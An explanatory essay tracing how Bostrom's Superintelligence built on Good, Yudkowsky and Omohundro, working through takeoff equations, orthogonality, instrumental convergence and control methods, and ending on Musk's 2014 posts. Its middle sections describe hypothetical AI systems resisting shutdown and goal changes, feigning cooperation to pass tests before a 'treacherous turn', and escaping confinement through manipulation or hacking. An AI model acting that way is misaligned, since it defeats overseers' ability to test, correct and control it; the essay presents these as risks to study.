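# How Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence carried specialist arguments about AI risk to technology leaders

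## What was the argument about superintelligent AI before 2014, and who was making it?

In July 2014, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the University of Oxford. Bostrom argues that machines may one day become far more capable than people, and that people could then permanently lose control of them. Within months, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, three of the best-known figures in American technology, had recommended the book. Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had stepped down as its chairman that February but remained a technology adviser there, and he co-chaired his charitable foundation. Altman, aged 29, had just taken charge of Y Combinator,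 a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups.

Most of the ideas in *Superintelligence* predate the book. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes his contribution as applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. He introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) restates the definition as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition therefore covers some futures in which people survive. Superintelligence and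 nanotechnology both ranked high on his 2002 list of such risks.

Bostrom cares about improbable disasters because so many future lives could be at stake. Khatchadourian reports a rough calculation that assumes a one per cent chance that trillions of digital minds will one day flourish across the cosmos. On that assumption, saving a billion people alive today would do far less good than cutting an existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent. The tiny cut would be worth a hundred billion times as much. Many people reject this kind of calculation, but anyone who accepts it can think catastrophe unlikely and still consider it the most important thing to work on.

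### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than either of these terms. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964, published in 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, but he did not develop it there. Bostrom quoted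 the passage in his 2005 history but ended the quotation just before the proviso about control.

Good asserted in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he concluded that its arrival within the twentieth century was "more probable than not". Half in jest, he put its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he admitted that the value might be negative. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that it was fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

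That last figure is a guess, and this is the weak point of the argument. Good gives a reason to think the machine could design a better one, but no basis for estimating how much better it would be or how long each round would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the explosion might be slow, and much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

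In the 1990s the people who took Good's idea most seriously met on the Extropians' email list. Extropians were a libertarian branch of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. They favoured superintelligence as a means to their other goals. Max More and Tom Morrow had launched *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute, in California, in 1992. Bostrom found the list in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and two years later he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give the movement a more academic footing. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom concedes that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but maintains that the best of them were ahead of anything in print.

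In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He called this turning point the singularity. In a mailing-list discussion collected as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pressed members to say exactly why they expected change to be so fast. Vinge's posts there distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff". The most explicit argument for rapid change that Hanson could find came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young man who had left high school to teach himself.

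Yudkowsky's model starts from the observation that human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. If computers as able as those engineers took over the work, they would need two years for the first doubling. They would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point the formula gives infinite computing power. Hanson objected that research does not behave like this. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the rate at which computers improved, and he did not expect that doubling the number of chip researchers would halve the time they needed. He also asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the model to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He added that,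 given hardware equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could build a greater-than-human intelligence within five years, with the singularity following between an hour and a year later. Hanson's objection was better supported, but it counts against this particular curve and leaves open how much machines would add to research once they could do all of it.

At this stage Yudkowsky wanted to bring the singularity about sooner. He posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and other lists on 1 January 2000, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of his Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July of that year. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By its own account, Yudkowsky realised over the next three years that such a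 system would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. By 2004, in Bostrom's summary, Yudkowsky believed that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would have deadly unintended consequences. He proposed instead to start an AI off so that it would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect, and then act on that.

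The institute later moved to Silicon Valley, and its ideas reached investors there well before Bostrom's book did. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with profoundly influencing the financier Peter Thiel's early AI investments and helping to connect Thiel with DeepMind, a London AI company.

### Omohundro's chess robot

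Good had left open why a machine might not be docile. The clearest early answer came from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, disputes the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. He had ten minutes to make the case at the conference in Memphis, and he built it around a chess-playing robot, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

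He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however engineers built the system. A chess robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so a robot able to foresee this will act to prevent it. It will also resist changes to its goal, because it would play less chess if it no longer cared about the game. More computing power, energy and matter would help it play more or better, so it will try to get them, and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives it a reason to avoid hurting people in the process. It would do all this without malice or emotion, even if no programmer had asked for it.

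Omohundro supported this with a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by its own preferences. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and would approach the behavior of the rational agent in economics textbooks, with a fixed and well-protected measure of success. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system in a conflict that might gain by deliberately adding a taste for revenge to its goals as a deterrent.

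Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for careful design. The argument also depends heavily on his definition of the systems it covers. A program that only ranks moves on a board, with no model of the plug in the wall, could not conclude that it should guard the plug. The argument concerns systems that plan over the real world and their own future in it, and in 2008 nobody had one to test. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls people reacting to the argument by standing up at his lectures, red in the face and screaming.

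### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom arrived at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in the early 2000s. He already knew James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, written more than a hundred books and produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. In 2005 Martin gave the university over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that a small portion of the gift funded FHI, with enough money to support a few people for three years. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, but Ough found only second-hand versions of that story.

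FHI at first worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, with a side interest in global catastrophes, and shifted towards AI only in the early 2010s. It gave the older arguments about AI an academic base. Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, both Extropians, joined the staff, and Bostrom wrote a paper with Yudkowsky, who had no academic post or degree. The institute closed in April 2024.

### Why AI researchers kept away

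Leading scientists had voiced the worry decades earlier. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some point, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But AI research repeatedly failed to deliver, funding dried up in a series of "AI winters", and researchers retreated to separate problems such as vision or speech, where a modest success was still useful. When programs could barely recognise a cup, questions about what would follow from full success looked silly. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics avoided it for fear of being lumped in with them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 best-seller on the singularity probably did not ease that fear.

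Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, tried to get AI researchers to examine the question themselves. He had known Good, who called many of his own notions "partly baked ideas", and he thought people outside the field were now treating one of them as beyond question. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body, he commissioned a study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun but not Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering.

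The interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), describes three subgroups. The first, titled "Pace, Concerns, Control", studied long-term fears, the second studied nearer problems such as privacy and criminal use, and the third studied ethics and law. (Khatchadourian mentions only the first two, but Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also counts three.) The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to check the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

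The interim report does not include the reasoning behind that verdict, so it is better evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009 than of whether they were right. Their confidence varied. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian he would be uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty of safety for fifty years. Selman recalled the general attitude as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

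### What had changed by 2014

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from five years after Asilomar, Selman reports that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds about the pace of progress, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that some other system would supply a description of the scene. No system could do this until deep learning, which trains neural networks, large webs of simple connected units, on many examples. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed only several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman admits that the field had not foreseen this success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks, which Good had considered promising in 1964.

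In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto convinced many people by winning ImageNet, the leading image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. The following year, DeepMind showed a system that learned to play Atari video games, including Breakout, from the screen's pixels and the score. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Accounts of the price differ; McGill (2025), a blogger, gives $650 million in *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, a set of notes on Hagey's article. Musk had been an early investor in the company.

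None of this was close to superintelligence. In 2015 Khatchadourian still wrote that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door, and Selman found no consensus among his colleagues on what, if anything, to do. But a technology executive in 2014 could see a learning machine work and what Google would pay for one, which had not been true when the panel met. Bostrom had been struggling since about the time of Asilomar with a general book on existential risks. Its chapter on AI kept growing until he pasted it into a new file and wrote a book about AI instead.

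## What does the book argue, step by step?

Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom had also sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology for the abandoned general book, but that many of those dangers came to seem less compelling to him. The book on AI came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom says he wanted people to see that if AI research achieved its original ambition, it might be the most important event in human history and could carry an existential risk. He also wanted to make enough progress on the problem that other people could see which research projects to take up.

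Bostrom (2014) wrote *Superintelligence* for an earlier version of himself rather than for executives, and admits that this could be a narrow audience. He thinks a breakthrough in AI is only "somewhat likely" this century, and does not claim that it is near or that anyone can date it precisely. Most of the book is about what would happen after such a breakthrough, so a reader could expect human-level AI in 2100 and still accept nearly all of the argument.

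### What he borrowed and what he added

*Superintelligence* starts from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom writes that Good may have been the first to state its essentials, and this time he quotes Good's famous passage to the end, including the proviso about control that most of the book is about.

Bostrom takes from Omohundro the argument that a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, but he draws more on Yudkowsky. He quotes Yudkowsky on why people misjudge the distance between a stupid person and a clever one, and gives part of a late chapter to Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what people would want if they were better informed. Yudkowsky had also written a paper on Good's thesis, arguing that the central question was the return on reinvestment, or how much better a mind gets when it uses its own thinking to improve itself. Bostrom's analysis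 of takeoff is about the same question.

Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who had organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012, writes in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* that Yudkowsky had already expressed all of the book's big ideas, usually in blog posts or on mailing lists. But he adds that Yudkowsky had never written anything as thorough, and that Bostrom made themes that usually sound like science fiction hard for a sober reader to dismiss. Brundage (2015), who is more sympathetic to the book, reaches a similar verdict in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*. He judges Bostrom's treatment clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any earlier work, most of which was in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books.

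Both reviewers are probably right. Bostrom's main contribution was to organize the ideas. He named them, stated each as a thesis with its exceptions, and connected them into a single argument, so that a critic could point to the step that looked weak.

### The sparrows and the owl

The book opens with a fable. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides that an owl could help with the work, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, the elder, proposes sending out scouts for an owlet or an egg. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus answers that taming sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to study taming and soon find that it is as difficult as Pastus said, especially without an owl to practise on.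 The story stops there, and Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

The owl stands for a superintelligence, and taming it stands for the control problem, which is how to make sure that such a system does what its makers intend. The flock needs both an egg and a method of taming, and the danger is getting the egg first. Bostrom also uses the sparrows who stay behind to admit that researchers in his own field have to study something that does not exist yet.

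Readers did not always see this. In the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which discussed the book online from September 2014, one member reported trying the fable on acquaintances who also knew the book's title. Most thought it was about the futility of bending nature to human wishes. The test was informal, but it suggests that the fable works best on people who have already heard the argument. Another member objected that the sparrows would learn more by raising young owls, experimenting on them and killing them before they grew too large. Bostrom has an answer to this objection, but it depends on most of the book's argument.

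### The chain of premises

Bostrom does not number his premises. As a list, with the support for each, they run as follows.

1. Several routes lead to superintelligence. Besides AI proper, Bostrom considers whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it as software), biological enhancement such as embryo selection, brain implants, and better networks and organisations. This supports the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility, since a dead end on one route would leave others open.
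2. Once a machine reaches about the human level, its passage to superintelligence may be fast. The support comes from an analysis of how hard further improvement would be and how much effort would go into it.
3. The first system to get there may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. This depends on takeoff being fast or at least moderate.
4. Intelligence does not determine goals. This is the orthogonality thesis, and it holds or fails whatever the speed of takeoff.
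5. Agents with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, the descendant of Omohundro's drives.
6. Most goals that are simple to specify would end badly if a superintelligence pursued them. Orthogonality allows a superintelligence to have such a goal, and convergence explains why having it would be dangerous to bystanders.
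7. Tests on a weak system may not reveal how a strong one will behave. This follows from instrumental convergence, because looking harmless is useful to an agent with almost any goal.

Bostrom sums up the case for catastrophe using only the first system's advantage, orthogonality and convergence. He argues that together they make existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, where "default" means what happens without special effort to prevent it. His claims about simple goals and testing address the two objections most people think of, that the makers would choose a sensible goal and that they would test the system before releasing it.

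### How fast might takeoff be?

Bostrom defines takeoff as beginning when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country. It ends when the machine far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try out policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could apply the systems they already had but could hardly build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand.

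He concedes that history offers no example of anything but the slow kind. The Industrial Revolution took decades at the least and the Agricultural Revolution took centuries, so the base rate for a change of that size within a few years is zero. His case for speed rests on a formula instead:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, the inverse of how readily it responds to a given amount of effort. Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the reading group, points out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) that the equation is true by definition. If a team doubles its effort and the system improves no faster, the system's recalcitrance has doubled. The equation therefore can't predict anything by itself, and the predictions come from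 what Bostrom says about optimization power and recalcitrance near the human level.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low there. A project that reached human level on modest hardware could buy more, and a program that runs on a single PC could expand a few thousandfold for a million dollars. He calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. There could also be a content overhang. He imagines a program that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, so that it would master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Or progress might depend on one missing insight, and the system that had it would jump from below the human level to far above it.

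Bostrom adds Yudkowsky's point that people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the range of intelligence. Their brains are almost identical, and on a scale that starts with mice and chimpanzees they are close together. A machine could therefore improve slowly for years, seeming stupid throughout, and then pass both of them within a month or so.

Grace was not persuaded by the argument about overhangs. She expected developers to use up these easy gains before machines reached human level. For example, she thought a machine that could read would have read most of the internet before it became as clever as a person.

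The other half of the formula, optimization power, would rise for two reasons. First, people would put more effort, money and researchers into a system that showed promise. Then, if the system kept improving, it would reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Each gain in capability would then add to the optimization power behind the next gain.

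Ordinary organisations are a long way from any crossover, as Grace shows with a rough calculation about Google. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company's own work speeds up by 0.05 per cent. That feedback is far too weak to produce an explosion. Bostrom's argument requires a machine whose output consists mostly of the things that go into making a better machine.

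### Two cases with numbers

A numerical example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system's intelligence, *I*, is 1 when it takes over all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, at 0.46 a year. That figure gives a doubling every 18 months, which Bostrom takes as roughly the historical pace of hardware and software improvement combined.

Suppose first that recalcitrance stays constant, at 1. Then

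d*I*/d*t* = 0.46 × *I*

and the solution is exponential growth, *I* = e^(0.46*t*). Intelligence doubles every 1.5 years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the system reaches 1,000 after about 15 years.

Now suppose that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve. Dividing by 1/*I* is the same as multiplying by *I*, which gives

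d*I*/d*t* = 0.46 × *I*²

and the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.46*t*). The system reaches 2 after 1.1 years, 4 after 1.6 years and 8 after 1.9 years, each doubling taking half as long as the one before. At 1/0.46, or about 2.2 years, the bottom of the fraction becomes zero and the formula gives infinite intelligence. This curve has the same shape as the series of two years, one year and six months that Yudkowsky had offered the Extropians in the 1990s.

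In Bostrom's own version of the falling case, human researchers keep working on the system throughout. At the crossover their effort equals the machine's, so the total effort is twice as large as in the example above. The next doubling then takes seven and a half months, and the formula diverges after 18 months instead of 26.

Recalcitrance may also rise as the easy improvements run out. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that if recalcitrance grows in step with effort, the two eventually cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. With the same starting figures, the system then gains 0.46 every year.

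| If recalcitrance… | Growth equation | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 0.46 × *I* | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| falls in inverse proportion to *I* | 0.46 × *I*² | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| rises in proportion to *I* | 0.46 | 2.2 years | about 2,170 years |

Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first, leaving harder ones for later, and he argues that takeoff could still be fast under moderately rising recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. Benthall is therefore mistaken when he writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, though neither of Bostrom's numerical cases includes it.

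All three rows use the same formula and the same starting point, but their answers range from about two years to two thousand. The model also assumes that one number can measure intelligence, that the system puts all its ability into improving itself, that a single rule for recalcitrance holds over a thousandfold range, and that the work never has to wait for an experiment or a new chip factory. Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms, and he presents his cases only as illustrations. He adds that the falling pattern would break down near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

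His evidence for falling recalcitrance is weak. He infers the fall from the 18-month doubling, assuming that roughly constant effort produced it. If the effort going into computers was growing over those decades, the same doubling would be consistent with recalcitrance falling much less, or not at all.

Both explosive cases in the table are moderate takeoffs by Bostrom's definitions. Intelligence would have to double about every two and a half hours to rise a thousandfold within one day. Bostrom thinks it could even double within seconds in some scenarios, where the improvement happens in software or draws on an overhang. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but that nobody can rule out a slow one.

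### From a head start to control

The speed of takeoff matters because it affects how many powerful systems there will be. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts thirty years, the two will have almost equal machines throughout. If it lasts a week, the leader will have finished before the rival begins. Bostrom therefore expects a fast or moderate takeoff to give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Its system could then form a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world with no serious opposition. A slower takeoff makes a multipolar outcome more likely, and he gives that a chapter of its own. (His advice that AI projects should cooperate and avoid racing each other belongs to this part of the argument.)

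An undated argument map from a university seminar, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists as a separate premise that the system must have the physical as well as the mental means to bring the Earth's resources under its control. Bostrom argues that the physical means could be very small. An ordinary screen might be enough if it allowed the system to pass enough information to a human accomplice. A large lead over everybody else in some skill that brings further power matters more. He lists six such skills: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money.

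This is among the most speculative parts of the book. Brundage notes that Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent on the Extropians' list, still saw no plausible way for one project to improve so much faster than the rest of the world.

### Goals and subgoals

Bostrom then considers whether such a system would use its power to do harm. According to his orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would not necessarily make it kinder than people, although many assume it would. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and holds that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. A superintelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or of calculating the digits of pi.

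The thesis is easier to accept because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He can grant that a being devoted entirely to sand is not fully rational, as a philosopher might object, because it might still be extremely good at achieving its goal. He also allows some exceptions, since a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

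As stated, this claim is about what is possible. To argue that AI is dangerous, Bostrom also has to show that bad goals are likely, and he does this with a point about engineering. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi it has stored, but very hard to write one that measures human flourishing or justice. He expects that a team concerned mainly with getting its AI to work will choose a goal that is easy to program. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about programmers and their methods, so it could be right for one way of building AI and wrong for another.

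The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of agents would find the same things useful. Bostrom names five. Three are familiar from Omohundro's chess robot: staying in existence, keeping its present goal and gathering resources. The other two are cognitive enhancement, which leads to better decisions, and better technology, which lets the agent make more of whatever it values from the same materials.

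Bostrom is more careful than Omohundro about the exceptions. Software can copy itself, so an AI might care more about preserving its goal than preserving any one copy of itself, and might accept being switched off if it expected its successor to share that goal. An agent might also change its own goals deliberately, for example to make its promises believable to a trading partner. Gathering resources without limit makes sense mainly for an agent with advanced technology and no rivals of similar power, so the frightening form of the thesis depends partly on the claim that one system will get far ahead.

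A singleton AI whose goal is to calculate more digits of pi can use more computers, and it can build them from any matter within reach. Human bodies contain usable atoms. People also live on resources that the AI could put to other uses, and they might try to switch it off. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct soon after such an AI emerges.

### Smiles and paperclips

Bostrom describes how goals that seem better than calculating pi could also go wrong. A superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its programmers forbade it to interfere with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A superintelligence told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains or, more thoroughly, copy their minds into computers and replay one minute of drugged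 bliss for ever.

Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that its programmers would reject. A superintelligence might do this even if it knew what the programmers meant, because the goal they gave it was to make people happy, not to do what they meant. Knowing their intentions would still be useful to it, since it could pretend to share them until it was too strong for anyone to stop.

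The book's best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of the observable universe into paperclips and the means of making them. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, published the same month as the book's American edition, Chen (2014) credits Bostrom with inventing the example and explains that Bostrom wanted to stop people from imagining a superintelligence as an especially clever human mathematician.

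In Bostrom's paperclip example, a goal with no upper limit leads to trouble, and adding a limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the goal is to make at least one million paperclips. An AI that reasons by probabilities can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the AI is 99.9999 per cent sure of success after the millionth clip, stopping then has an expected value of 0.999999. Making a few more clips raises that value slightly, and the goal includes no penalty for making them, so carrying on always scores higher than stopping.

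Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips does not help. The AI stops making clips, but it keeps counting and inspecting them, and it can always build more computers to search for mistakes it missed. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for this conversion of the world into equipment for a modest task. His other example is an AI that uses up the solar system to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics.

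The reasoning holds for an agent that maximises expected value and counts nothing as a drawback. Bostrom more or less says this, allowing that a special kind of motivation, or a penalty for large effects on the world, might prevent the disaster. But he claims it is much easier for people to convince themselves they have found a safe goal than to find one. Each repair in his examples looks sufficient until somebody thinks about it a little longer, and a superintelligence could think about it for much longer than its makers had.

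### Why testing may not settle it

Bostrom argues that engineers could not rely on their usual way of finding out whether something is safe, which is to try it. They might run an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it cooperated, as the reading group wanted to do when it proposed experimenting on a young owl. But a capable AI with a harmful goal would see the advantage of behaving well until its release, so it would pass the test just as a friendly one would.

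A test is evidence of whether an AI is friendly only to the extent that friendly and unfriendly AIs would respond to it differently. Suppose the testers think there is an even chance that their AI is friendly. If both kinds are certain to pass, the chance is still even after the test, however many times they repeat it. Inspecting the AI's internal workings might help, but Bostrom suspects that a sufficiently intelligent AI would expect the inspection and adjust its thinking accordingly.

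Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has been pretending to cooperate becomes strong enough to stop pretending. The turn can also happen without deception. In one version, the AI's goal is to please the project's sponsor. While it is weak, it does this best by answering questions well and earning money, which delights the sponsor. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the same goal more fully. The goal has not changed, and years of good behavior gave no warning.

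Bostrom also describes how a society might become less cautious about AI. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents that result from poor judgment, and smarter systems have fewer of them. After years of this, data support the lesson that smarter AI is safer, large industries depend on it, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. He thinks the lesson could be true of every system up to a certain level of intelligence and false above it.

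Bostrom's argument is weakest at the intermediate stage, when a system is clever enough to think of deceiving its testers but not clever enough to succeed. Such a system would give itself away and provide the warning people need. The argument is strongest if AI passes through this stage quickly, so it again relies on a fast takeoff.

### Two families of control methods

If the makers can't rely on testing, they have to solve the control problem before they switch on a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks they would get only one attempt. A project can fail harmlessly many times, for instance by running out of money, but an existential catastrophe removes the chance to try again.

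Bostrom sorts the possible methods of control into two families. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its makers might confine it and restrict its contact with the world (boxing), give it incentives to cooperate, limit its abilities or information (stunting), or install tripwires that detect dangerous activity and shut the system down. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. The makers might write out its rules or goals directly, give it only modest ambitions, enhance a mind whose motives are already acceptable, or specify a procedure for the system to work out the right goals itself. Yudkowsky's proposal, based on what people would want if they were better informed, is an example of such a procedure.

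According to the seminar's map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Bostrom concludes that only motivation selection could avert the disaster, because a superintelligence would probably escape any confinement by means its makers had not thought of. Safety would then depend mostly on the harder kind of work. Brundage, who admired the book, observed that none of its better solutions was detailed enough for anyone to build soon.

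## How did the book reach Elon Musk, and was he already worried?

Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter a month after it went on sale in Britain. He called it "worth reading" and wrote that people needed to be "super careful with AI", which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable". The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* describes a boot loader as the preliminary software that loads an operating system. Musk meant that humanity might bring a digital superintelligence into existence and then have no further part to play.

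Some copies of the first post are dated 2 August 2014 and others 3 August, and both dates are right because they reflect different time zones. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reproduces the post with a time of 10:33 p.m. on 2 August, which is New York time. That was 7:33 p.m. in California and 2:33 a.m. on 3 August in Universal Time.

Most of Musk's American followers could not yet buy the book in a shop. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, an ABC News report from the Monday, noted that the American release was still four weeks away. (Business Insider's *Elon Musk* went further and told readers that the book had not yet come out in English at all.)

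Nobody seems to have recorded how Musk got his copy. He could have ordered the British edition, or he could have heard about the book through the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Bostrom sat on its advisory board, its co-founder Martin Rees had written a blurb for the book, and Musk joined the same board at about this time. But the dates do not show whether he joined before or after reading the book. On 5 August, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) described Bostrom as a board member and Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX. By 1 September, the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) listed Musk as an adviser, and in late October CSER wrote that he had joined "several months ago". Someone on the board may have told him about the book, or the board may have invited him because of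 the posts.

It is also unclear how much of the book Musk had read. Newcomb wrote that Musk commented after reading it, and according to Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned*, the book had clearly had "a deep impact". Both seem to have relied on the posts, in which Musk mentioned no arguments or examples from the book.

### How the press took it up

The posts drew less attention at first than their later fame suggests. According to Emerj, a website on AI in business whose founder compiled a dated list of Musk's statements about AI, interest grew only after Musk spoke at MIT that October. The first post had 3,115 likes when Metz reproduced it in 2018. A 2017 post in which Musk called Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI "limited" had 36,000, though Musk also had many more followers by then.

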